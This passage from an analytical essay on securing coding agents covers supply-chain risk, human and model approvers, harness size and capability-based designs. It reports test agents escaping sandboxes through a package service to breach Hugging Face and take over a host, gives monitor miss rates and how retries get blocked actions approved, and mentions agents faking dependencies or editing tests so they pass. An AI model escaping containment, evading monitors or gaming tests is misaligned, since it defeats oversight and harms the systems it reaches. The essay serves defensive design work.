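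A minimum release age is a cruder control, but it would have worked against the TanStack attack. The package manager refuses any release newer than a set age, which gives other people time to find malware first. OpenAI was introducing such a setting when the attack happened, but the two employees' devices didn't have it yet. OpenAI says the new configuration would have prevented the download. A developer who waits relies on strangers to inspect the release and on the malware being noticeable. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, unless someone makes an exception for them.

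### The package service as a way out

The sandbox escape mentioned earlier, which ended in the break-in at Hugging Face, began in sandboxes that allowed package downloads. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a commercial package service that OpenAI ran internally.

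According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited unknown flaws in the package registry to reach the internet and to exchange messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They went to Hugging Face in July to look for solutions to their test tasks, and they also broke into one of OpenAI's research clusters. No outsider was directing them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI.

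In a revision of their May 2026 paper, Christodorescu and colleagues say that the isolation broke three principles:

- **Complete mediation.** The restrictions covered the agents' direct connections but not the requests that the package service could make for them.
- **Secure information flow.** The service's shared storage connected runs that were supposed to be separate.
- **Least privilege.** Access that OpenAI had granted for fetching packages let the agents do much more than that.

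One reading of the incident is that containment can't hold a capable model, because such a model will eventually find a weakness in whatever confines it. Several facts support this. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found flaws that its makers didn't know about. According to OpenAI's timeline, it finished rebuilding the package service on 8 July, and the agents got back onto the internet the same day. Another barrier failed too. Axios reports that on 19 July the agents used a recently disclosed flaw to take full control of a Linux machine underneath their test environment.

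Christodorescu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that these failures don't show containment to be inherently ineffective, and that it is especially hard to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services. Artifactory is one such service, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) cites release notes for a later version that list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Anderson's 1972 report requires a component in this position to be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse completely, and Artifactory was neither.

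Their reading explains the package service well. A server that could only hand out a fixed set of files, with no internet connection and no storage that agents could write to, would have given the agents much less to attack. Their reading explains the Linux machine less well, since most sandboxes also depend on a large kernel, and few developers can replace theirs with a small one. The Linux flaw was already public, though, so a timely update might have fixed it. Because the agents weren't inside a well-built boundary, the incident can't show whether they would have escaped from one.

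Christodorescu and colleagues also argue that an explicit boundary is easier to improve than a model's behaviour. People can analyse its rules, and if enforcement works, removing a permission never allows something the old rules forbade.

Restraining the models' behavior and monitoring their reasoning are also worthwhile, but neither takes the package service out of the trusted computing base. OpenAI later found that its production harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. It also estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

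OpenAI says its new controls should ensure that the compromise of a single workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet. If they work, an adversary has to defeat both the package service and another barrier, so the policy no longer depends on the package service alone.

The developer with the failing test can often avoid the route by installing the project's packages in a sandbox first and then starting the agent with no network. But the agent may then find that it needs something else. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) tested agents in that position on repositories that required a package they had no legitimate way to get. An agent could make the tests pass only by writing a substitute for the package or by changing the tests. SetupX, a tool that sets up repositories automatically, has reported success after tests passed with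 a fabricated dependency. Such a fake package doesn't break the developer's third clause, because it isn't a flaw planted by an outsider. But it does make a passing test poor evidence that the agent fixed anything, so whoever reviews the change should look for fake packages.

### Where the registry and the proxy stand

An adversary who controls a registry or proxy can choose what code it sends and read whatever reaches it. Maintainers need a separate row because hashes protect against a malicious registry but not a malicious maintainer.

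| Component | No credentials leave | Nothing outside the directory changes | No planted flaw in the merged code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public registry | In the base if installed code can read the keys, even if the registry is the only permitted address | In the base unless a sandbox limits what installed code can write | In the base, except for packages whose hashes came from a trustworthy source |
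| Package maintainers | In the base if installed code can read the keys and has any route out | In the base unless a sandbox limits what installed code can write | In the base unless someone reviews the package's own code |
| Package proxy | In the base if installed code can read the keys, or if the proxy runs on the laptop outside the sandbox | In the base unless a sandbox limits what installed code can write and the proxy runs on another machine | In the base, except for packages whose hashes came from a trustworthy source |

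## Does the approver have to be trusted, whether a person or a second model?

Most of the barriers described so far have exceptions that an approver can grant, such as letting a failed command run again outside the sandbox, allowing access to a new network address or permitting a write to a protected settings file. If approval is enough for an action to go ahead, an adversary who controlled the approver could break any clause that the action can break. The approver is therefore in the trusted computing base for every action they can turn from "ask" into "allow".

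An approved action may do far more than the prompt shows. Anthropic warns that an approved shell command isn't confined to the project folder, so approving the test command on a laptop with no sandbox approves everything the stranger's tests do. The approver is part of the trusted computing base except for actions they can't allow, such as those a deny rule blocks in every mode.

An outsider's text can lead the agent to request something harmful, and the developer may approve it without realising. This is a more practical concern than the developer leaking the keys on purpose, since the developer already owns them.

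Writing rules in advance doesn't remove the approver if the rules say "ask". Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of them outside the scope of its task. One group first wrote standing rules, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went through in that group. The group blocked a smaller share of out-of-scope actions, by about 20 percentage points, than people who reviewed every action individually.

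### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic published approval counts from Claude Code in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and later in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which also describes an experiment. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) report separate surveys of developers.

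| Source | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage counts | Claude Code users, number not given | Users approved 93% of prompts in the first count and 97% in the second |
| Anthropic's experiment | 1,053 paid testers | Testers refused a clearly dangerous command 13.6% of the time |
| Wu, Wermke and colleagues | 203 developers | 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review |
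| Salerno and colleagues | 107 software practitioners | 47.7% say they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default |

Most prompts concern harmless commands, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show carelessness. Better evidence comes from the experiment, in which Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline usually called approval fatigue. Developers guarding their own cloud keys might refuse more of them, since the testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also used the result to argue for its own automated approver.

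The surveys suggest human approvers still get tired. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful over time. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to help. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

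Many people turn off permission prompts, either entirely or for some commands. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips them, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands in advance. Many of those rules allow a whole programming language, which in practice allows almost anything. Someone who writes such a rule approves commands that nobody has seen yet.

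Even an attentive person may be unable to tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ordinary command to clean and rebuild a project. A file in the project defines what "clean" means, so the same command can delete temporary build files in one workspace and the source code and its history in another. The developer's test command has the same problem, since its text is identical whether the stranger's tests are harmless or malicious.

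People also rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing. A quarter of Salerno and colleagues' respondents focus on the command or title of a request, and 62.6% have doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to give approvers better information. In the study, 80 volunteers reviewed an office agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In a typical unsafe request, the agent asked to send a file to an approved recipient, but it had earlier built the file from data that the user had said must not be sent out. The volunteers couldn't tell this from the approval prompt alone.

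| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

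Better evidence more than halved the unsafe approvals, but reviewers took twice as long and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half the requests these reviewers saw were unsafe, which probably kept them more alert than a developer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand.

### A second model as the approver

The second model in Claude Code's auto mode is called the classifier. Claude Code first applies the developer's permission rules. It then allows most read-only actions and edits inside the project without review, and sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the classifier.

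As Anthropic describes it, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second reviews the same material and reasons before deciding, which clears most of the false alarms. The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's requests, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A human approver usually reads those explanations.

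Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced the classifier:

| Test set | Size | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by staff agents, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, wrongly allowed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out, wrongly allowed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the classifier usable but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

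Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In the experiment with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier, and its miss rate on those artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic fixed some of the weaknesses. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% with the additional safeguards off, so the result reflects the models more than the classifier.

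In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a developer who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in three products, using tasks that deliberately left the limits of the request vague. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, Qwen Code's 28 of 35, and Codex's 78 of 84. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The high miss rates therefore partly reflect how little the classifiers had been told and aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

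When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits, the classifiers missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions. In some of Codex's remaining misses, its classifier rated the action as poorly authorised but approved it anyway because the risk seemed moderate.

In the running example, "Fix the failing test" mentions none of the three clauses, so the developer should state them. Anthropic says the classifier treats such a statement as a reason to block. But the classifier gets the statement by rereading the conversation at each check, and the statement can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

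A model that reads only the command also can't tell a harmless test suite from a malicious one. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in a container with no network, reports the effects to a second model, and restores the earlier state if that model rejects them. In tests where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the command started, harmful outcomes occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. Its designers still list the approver as a trusted component, along with the container and the restore mechanism.

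### What 99% means over many attempts

Christodorescu and colleagues' 99%-accurate monitor would probably miss at least one of a hundred independent attempts, even though it sounds better than any of these approvers. The chance that it stops them all is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, which leaves the 63% chance of a miss mentioned earlier.

An attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of getting past this monitor. Six would be enough at a miss rate of 11%, as in the experiment with paid testers, and four at 17%.

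Real attempts aren't independent, because misses tend to share causes, such as the unstated rules in Yang and colleagues' study. Suppose the monitor always misses the same 1% of bad requests and always stops the rest. An agent that repeats one randomly chosen bad request a hundred times then has only a 1% chance of getting it through. The 63% figure is therefore too pessimistic for an agent that keeps making the same innocent mistake.

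An attacker who searches for and finds a request in the 1% that the monitor misses can use it every time, against every developer with the same monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues note that attackers have efficient methods for finding such inputs, so the 63% may be far too optimistic for a determined attacker. People's misses also depend on what came before, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

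Repeating a blocked action can also get it approved. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's classifier three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Claude Code limits retries by switching back to human approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. With an 11% miss rate and independent attempts, three tries still give about a 30% chance of getting an action through. If all three are blocked, the decision goes to a person who may be tired of prompts.

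Adding a person behind the classifier may achieve less than their separate catch rates suggest. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

### When something firmer lies behind the approver

A fallible approver is still useful. If it stops nine out of ten harmful actions that an agent takes by mistake, the developer has about a tenth as many accidents. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Developers mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the result agrees with the experiment.

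Whether this is good enough depends on what happens when the approver allows a hostile command. Suppose the developer runs the whole job in a virtual machine that holds no cloud keys and shares only the project folder. If a hostile command runs there, there are no keys for it to send, and it can't reach the laptop's other folders. The approver is then defence in depth. It reduces how often hostile commands test the virtual machine's isolation and prevents some damage inside the project, but the credential and directory clauses don't depend on it. On an ordinary laptop with readable keys and an open network, the approver may be the only barrier, and a single mistake can expose the keys.

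Defence in depth requires a boundary that the approver can't remove. If the same person or model approves both a command and its release from the sandbox, one mistake defeats both barriers. In auto mode, the agent can name the network addresses that a sandboxed command needs, and Claude Code opens them if the classifier approves the command. If sandboxed commands can read keys, the classifier therefore remains in the trusted computing base for the credential clause. Hiding the keys removes the classifier from the base for that clause, provided it can't approve access to them.

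Anthropic's documentation calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". It tells developers to use isolation when they skip all permission prompts, but treats isolation as an additional defence in auto mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's launch announcement, recommends isolated environments because the classifier may allow some risky actions. The launch advice is safer for a stranger's repository on a laptop with cloud keys, because the credential clause allows no misses.

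Approving actions does little for the clause on planted flaws. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without consulting the classifier, on the reasoning that someone can review the changes later. The approver matters to this clause mainly if it can let the agent merge its own work, which the classifier blocks by default unless a human has approved the change. Otherwise the clause depends on whoever reviews the finished code. Reviewing code carefully is a separate skill from approving actions carefully, or at least a separate habit. In Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved some type of action without a close look.

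## How small can the trusted part be made?

The trusted computing base on the developer's laptop now consists of the harness and its file tools, hooks, MCP servers, the editor, the package service, the approver, and the underlying operating system. Engineers have tried to shrink trusted computing bases since the 1970s, for two separate reasons. Less code usually contains fewer mistakes, so any cut helps a little. People also have a realistic chance of checking all of a small base, but a modest cut may not make that possible. Halving a million-line program probably removes many flaws, yet half a million lines is still too much to read closely, and an attacker needs only one flaw that everybody missed.

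In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a protection mechanism should be as simple and small as possible, a principle they called economy of mechanism. They reasoned that ordinary use exposes most bugs because they disrupt someone's work, but it rarely exposes gaps in protection because ordinary users don't try to open files they have no right to open. Somebody has to look for those gaps deliberately, such as by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much code.

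Small code can still be wrong, as Li's reviews of the command checker ShellPlan showed.

### Security kernels and their exceptions

A security kernel is the core of an operating system, meant to hold all the security-critical code. If the kernel can be proved secure, the security policy no longer depends on any other software. But *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) pointed out that systems built this way kept acquiring trusted programs outside the kernel.

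Printing was one reason the trusted part grew beyond the kernel. A spooler stores documents until the printer is free, so on a military system it had to read files at every level of secrecy. The kernel stopped any program with access to secret files from changing less secret ones, in case the program used them to pass secrets down. The spooler therefore couldn't delete an unclassified document after printing it. Designers exempted the spooler from the rule, which made the policy depend on the spooler as well as the kernel. Backup programs and network software needed exemptions too, and nobody had a method for proving that a kernel and its exempt programs were secure together.

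Rushby argued that imposing one rule on every component, whatever its job, leads to exceptions that enlarge the trusted part. The same happens when a sandbox blocks all network access but makes an exception for package downloads, because the package service then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Rushby proposed starting from an imaginary system in which each component has its own machine and cables run only between components that need to communicate. One example is a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it reaches a network. The software on the computer's side is too large to verify, and it has to send some unencrypted routing information past the encryption unit. Rushby's design puts a simple program, the censor, on that side route to check that the data passing through looks like routing information. The censor is then the only software that the security policy depends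 on. The large program doesn't have to be correct, because no other cable bypasses the encryption unit.

A separation kernel keeps components on one processor as isolated as if they ran on separate machines, and leaves security policies to the few components that must enforce them. *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) limits the bottom layer to separation because security kernels that perform every trusted function tend to become large and complex.

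A developer who runs the agent in a virtual machine, with one small proxy as the only way out, has built something similar to Rushby's design. The virtual machine monitor isolates the agent, and the proxy does the censor's job. But Rushby's censor only reduces illicit communication to an acceptable rate. A cloud key is a few dozen characters long, so it can leak even at a very low rate. It is safer to keep the key out of the virtual machine.

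### What it cost to check everything once

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described the best-known fully checked kernel in *seL4* (2009). seL4 is a microkernel, which provides only basics such as memory protection and communication between programs. Programs outside the kernel handle the rest, including file systems. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. The team proved that the C code meets its specification, and a computer checked every step of the proof.

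Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on work specific to seL4 and the rest on reusable tools. It was roughly 200,000 lines long. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the assembly code were correct, so these stayed in the trusted computing base.

At the 2009 rate, proving a program of 1.1 million lines correct would have taken about 1,400 person-years if effort had grown only in proportion to size. Proof tools have improved a great deal since then, so this figure doesn't predict the effort needed today, but it explains why the people who wanted a proof started by making the kernel small.

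### A working harness in about 100 lines

Coding agents can work with very little code of their own. Among the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, the smallest is mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It has a loop, a prompt template, one tool (the shell) and limits on cost and number of steps. The largest, Codex, has about 1.1 million lines of Rust.

Barbaste and colleagues put the range of harness sizes at three orders of magnitude, but the ratio depends on what one counts. Codex is about 11,000 times the size of mini-SWE-agent's core and about 220 times the size of its whole source tree of around 5,000 lines. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, mini-SWE-agent's reported score in spring 2026 was above 74%, compared with 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. The systems ran different models, so the scores don't rank the harnesses,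 but they do show that a harness doesn't need a million lines of code to fix bugs.

Much of the extra code has little to do with fixing bugs. Excluding tests, about three-fifths of OpenCode consists of terminal, web and desktop interfaces and a software development kit. Codex has more than 100,000 lines for plugins, live voice and connections to other programs. Removing these features could be a first step toward a smaller trusted base.

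But some of the extra code is protection, and removing a command checker or a sandbox makes the trusted computing base larger even though the harness gets smaller. Codex has policy rules, an automated reviewer and sandboxes for three operating systems. The only safety code in mini-SWE-agent's core is the two limits, although the agent can also run commands in a container. If the developer ran it directly on the laptop, it would pass any command from the model to the shell, and whether the credential and directory clauses held would depend on the model and the stranger's tests.

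Harness size also leaves out the software the harness runs on. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, although any one machine uses only part of it. Swapping Codex for mini-SWE-agent removes about a million lines but leaves the kernel, the shell, the Python interpreter and all the libraries. The swap might still be worthwhile, since far more people have inspected Linux than any harness, and the harness is newer and constantly handles text from strangers. For the credential and directory clauses, though, a million-line harness inside a virtual machine that holds no keys is safer than a 100-line harness outside it, because the harness inside isn't part of the trusted computing base for those clauses.

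### Code that leaves the core but keeps its privileges

A designer can also shrink the core by moving functions into tools and add-ons. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) warns that this helps only if the functions lose privileges in the move and something checks their calls to the core. Otherwise the designer "merely relocates complexity without reducing authority". A microkernel is supposed to meet both conditions. A file system outside the kernel runs as an ordinary program and has to request every resource it uses from the kernel.

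Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that manages its user's files, messages and online accounts, and three others of the same type. They aren't coding agents, but they have similar parts. One of them, Nanobot, has a core loop of under 6,000 lines. Most of Nanobot's functions are tools that use the same interface as tools written by outsiders.

The researchers tried 16 attacks on each assistant and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three tries.

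| Assistant | Design | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 |
| NemoClaw | Wraps OpenClaw in a sandbox | 11 |
| IronClaw | Rebuilt with security as a goal | 7, with 4 not applicable |
| Nanobot | Small core | 7, with 1 not applicable |

Nanobot's result is probably weaker evidence for small cores than it looks. Nanobot withstood all five attacks on sandboxing, but the researchers had switched on its sandbox, which is off by default. All four applicable attacks through a malicious add-on succeeded: the add-on could slip extra commands into a tool call, download and run new code, read another add-on's private log, and write to the assistant's memory. These attacks succeeded where Nanobot's designers had moved functions out of the core without taking away their authority. The four assistants also differ in many ways, so the totals can't isolate the effect of size.

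### L3M's capability tokens

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a harness built at Amazon that takes privileges away from the tools themselves. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that also lets programmers state and prove facts about their code. They assume that the model follows any instructions in an attacker's text, then ask what it could do.

L3M's answer relies on capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each grant one specific permission:

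1. A person writes a grant for the agent. It lists, for example, the directories the agent may use, the branches it may change and the hosts it may contact.
2. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission in the grant. The token records its own limits, so a network token contains the list of permitted hosts.
3. L3M offers the model only the tools that these tokens cover. A tool for fetching web pages is absent if the agent has no network token.
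4. When a tool acts, it passes its token to the code that deals with the operating system, and that code checks the limits again. For files, the second check catches links that lead out of the permitted directories.

A tool without the right token can't form the forbidden call, because the call takes the token as an argument and only one module can create the token. A separate program inspects every build and rejects code that creates a token outside that module or accesses the operating system from a module that isn't on a short list. Current harnesses usually leave such checks to individual tools, so the shell can bypass them.

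The agent can also write new tools for itself. Each tool is a Lean program whose type lists the permissions it needs. L3M gives the tool only tokens that the agent already holds, so writing a tool gives the agent no new authority.

Eisenach and colleagues proved facts about several of these checks, and they state what each proof leaves open.

| What they proved | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
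| A file tool can't name a path that climbs out of the agent's directories | Other code has to catch misleading links while the agent runs |
| Start-up creates no token that the grant doesn't confer | The build checks, and no proof, prevent forged tokens |
| A new sub-agent's grant never exceeds its parent's | A person can widen a grant later |
| By default, a reviewer sees every call to a tool whose effects nobody can undo and no token limits | The reviewer can be wrong |
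| L3M can restore a recorded edit to the exact bytes it replaced | Git's storage has to return the bytes it saved |

These proofs cover separate checks, whereas the seL4 proof covers a whole kernel's C code. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together confine the agent, but they haven't proved it. They also haven't proved that a malicious Lean program can't affect the machine while L3M loads it. Nor have they proved that a patch is correct, so the proofs don't support the clause on planted flaws.

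### Everything that L3M trusts

Eisenach and colleagues publish an unusually complete list of what the guarantees depend on:

- the person who writes the grant and answers requests for review
- Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, and its compiler
- six small C files that make system calls
- the Linux kernel
- four programs that L3M starts: git, tmux (which manages terminal sessions), unshare (which isolates a process) and timeout (which stops a process that runs too long)
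- a fixed set of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities
- the model provider's interface
- the settings and the record of grants

This list excludes the model, tool results, rule files, plugins and anything in the repository. A hostile rule file can cause the model to attempt a forbidden write, but it can't add a permission to the grant.

The trusted part includes the provider's interface because the provider receives whatever the agent reads. The model can stay outside it, since the model's replies can obtain only what the grant allows.

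The list is short, but it includes all of Linux and a compiler, so L3M's trusted base isn't small in the sense that seL4's is. L3M has reduced the agent's own part of the base, which nobody had checked before. That part also receives text from outsiders, so the reduction is useful even with Linux underneath.

The guarantees also depend on which permissions a person grants. L3M lets a person grant an unrestricted shell, which Eisenach and colleagues exclude from their argument, or give one agent both private code and access to any host.

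A more careful user can split the work much as Rushby split the encryption device. One agent reads the private code and has no network access. Another has network access and sees only messages from the first. If those messages always total *k* bytes, and the agents share no other channel, the second agent can reveal at most 8*k* bits about the code, however much it sends. This limit is useful for a large codebase but does little to protect the developer's cloud keys, because a key would fit in one short message.

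### Designs with longer lists

Three other designs also put enforcement outside the agent's model, and each has a different reason for a larger base.

| Design | Parts built for agents | Other parts it names |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentKernel* | An identity registry, a security kernel, three adapters, two model-based classifiers | Part of the Linux kernel, cryptography |
| *Agent libOS* | Runtime managers, set-up code, accepted modules, resource providers, the human who approves requests | The Python interpreter, storage, the operating system |
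| *AGATE* | A decision program, adapters, policy declarations, records of approvals and data sources, an evidence store | The host harness's interception of tool calls, its approval events, its access controls |

*AgentKernel* leaves the agent's own model out of the base but includes the two classifiers mentioned earlier. One filters text before it reaches the agent. The other checks whether an action fits the user's goal when fixed rules can't determine this. The paper's formal list of trusted components omits both classifiers, but its discussion of limitations includes them and describes the base as large and not minimised.

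The credential and directory clauses may not need these classifiers, because AgentKernel also uses the Linux kernel to limit which files and addresses a tool can reach. If fixed rules alone set those limits, a fooled classifier can't break either clause. The designers raise the possibility of removing the second classifier for this reason, but they haven't shown that the fixed rules are sufficient and have yet to run tests under realistic conditions.

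*Agent libOS* shows how a convenience can enlarge the trusted base. Its optional graphical interface uses Electron, a framework for building desktop programs from web browser components. Turning the interface on adds Electron, the interface's own files and all the packages they depend on to the base, because this code can reach the human operator's controls. An attacker who compromised one of those packages might be able to interfere with approvals. Developers who don't need the interface can leave all of this code out.

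*AGATE* has a short list of its own parts because it attaches to existing harnesses, including OpenCode and OpenClaw, without changing their code. It can check a tool call only if the harness passes the call on, and it can honour an approval only if the harness accurately reports that a person gave one. These dependencies are the reason for its designers' warning, quoted earlier, about leaving the rest of the harness off the list. How firmly AGATE can block a call also depends on what each harness allows. A developer who adds a small tool like this still has to trust the million-line harness as much as before.

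### What a smaller base costs

Making the trusted part smaller can mean giving up features. Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's good result partly to its smaller feature set, which made some attacks impossible to try. A user who wants the missing features has to accept the risk of the attacks they make possible.

Eisenach and colleagues measured how much less work an agent completes when its tools are restricted. They ran L3M on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with three attempts at each. In one version, the model had no shell, and each of its tools was either reversible or limited by a token. They also ran Claude Code with its permission checks bypassed. Every version used Claude Opus 5.

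| Version | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 59.5% | 53.0 |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 |
| L3M with a shell, a second model reviewing its use | 43.2% | 107.3 |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% | 53.3 |
| L3M without a shell or agent-written tools | 24.3% | 41.5 |

In the reviewed version shown here, L3M rejected a call if the two models still disagreed about it.

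Removing the shell cut the share of solved tasks from 41.7% to 27.0%. Eisenach and colleagues say that the restricted version can do about two thirds of what the shell makes possible. Counted by individual attempts, the figure is just over half, since 18 succeeded without the shell and 34 with it. The difference in solved tasks is about five, so another set of tasks could give quite a different result.

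The gap between Claude Code and L3M with a shell has other causes. Nobody had tuned L3M's prompts or tool descriptions, and its designers expect tuning to raise its scores. Review didn't measurably change how many tasks L3M solved, but it roughly doubled the model calls per success.

Refusing harmless work is another drawback, and some designs do it much more often than others. *Agent libOS* reports no wrongful refusals in 119 cases from its own evaluation. *AGATE* refused at least one action in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. It compares outgoing text with text the agent has read, so legitimate copying can look like a leak. The same method missed a real violation when the agent reworded what it was sending.

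The developer with the failing test can't use the simplest restriction in the table, removing the shell without replacing it, because something has to run the test to check the fix. L3M can run it through a shell command with no network access, a build recipe that a person has approved, or a container. In all three cases, the stranger's code runs on top of a full operating system kernel, even if the harness is cut to 100 lines.

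## Can the model be left out when the policy limits actions?

The clauses on credentials and the project directory both forbid actions. The developer can sometimes leave the model out of the trusted computing base for both without special machinery, for example by using the virtual machine described earlier, which holds no cloud keys and shares only the project folder. As long as the machine's isolation holds, complying with either clause doesn't depend on what the model writes, so nobody has to predict the model's behavior.

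Christodorescu and colleagues want security arguments about agents to hold whichever model is inside the boundary. That model may attack the boundary, so a sandbox has to withstand any request from a hostile model, just as an operating system kernel has to withstand any call from a hostile program.

The directory clause usually stays this simple, because fixing a test rarely requires writing outside that directory. The credential clause gets harder when the agent needs the keys, or something stored with them, to do its work.

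### When the agent needs a secret and the network

Suppose the failing test checks that the project can log in to a cloud service. To find the fault, the agent has to read a settings file that also contains the developer's keys, and look up the service's documentation online. A sandbox can allow or refuse each kind of access, but once it allows both, it can't distinguish an ordinary search from one with a key hidden in it. A proxy that swaps a placeholder for the real key lets the test log in, but it doesn't help if the agent has to examine the key itself.

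Information-flow control labels data and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. An integrity label records whether an outsider could have written or altered the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. Before a tool call, ordinary code compares the labels on the call with the policy. Whether a search may go ahead then depends on the data that went into it as well as on whether the agent has network access.

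### How CaMeL plans before it reads

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it handles a request:

1. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python without seeing the emails, files or web pages that the plan will handle.
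2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from. A value derived from other values inherits their history.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call and the history of its arguments against a policy, then allows or refuses it.

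CaMeL calls the tags on these values capabilities. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), each tag records a value's sources and permitted readers. Unlike L3M's tokens, the tags describe data and grant no permission.

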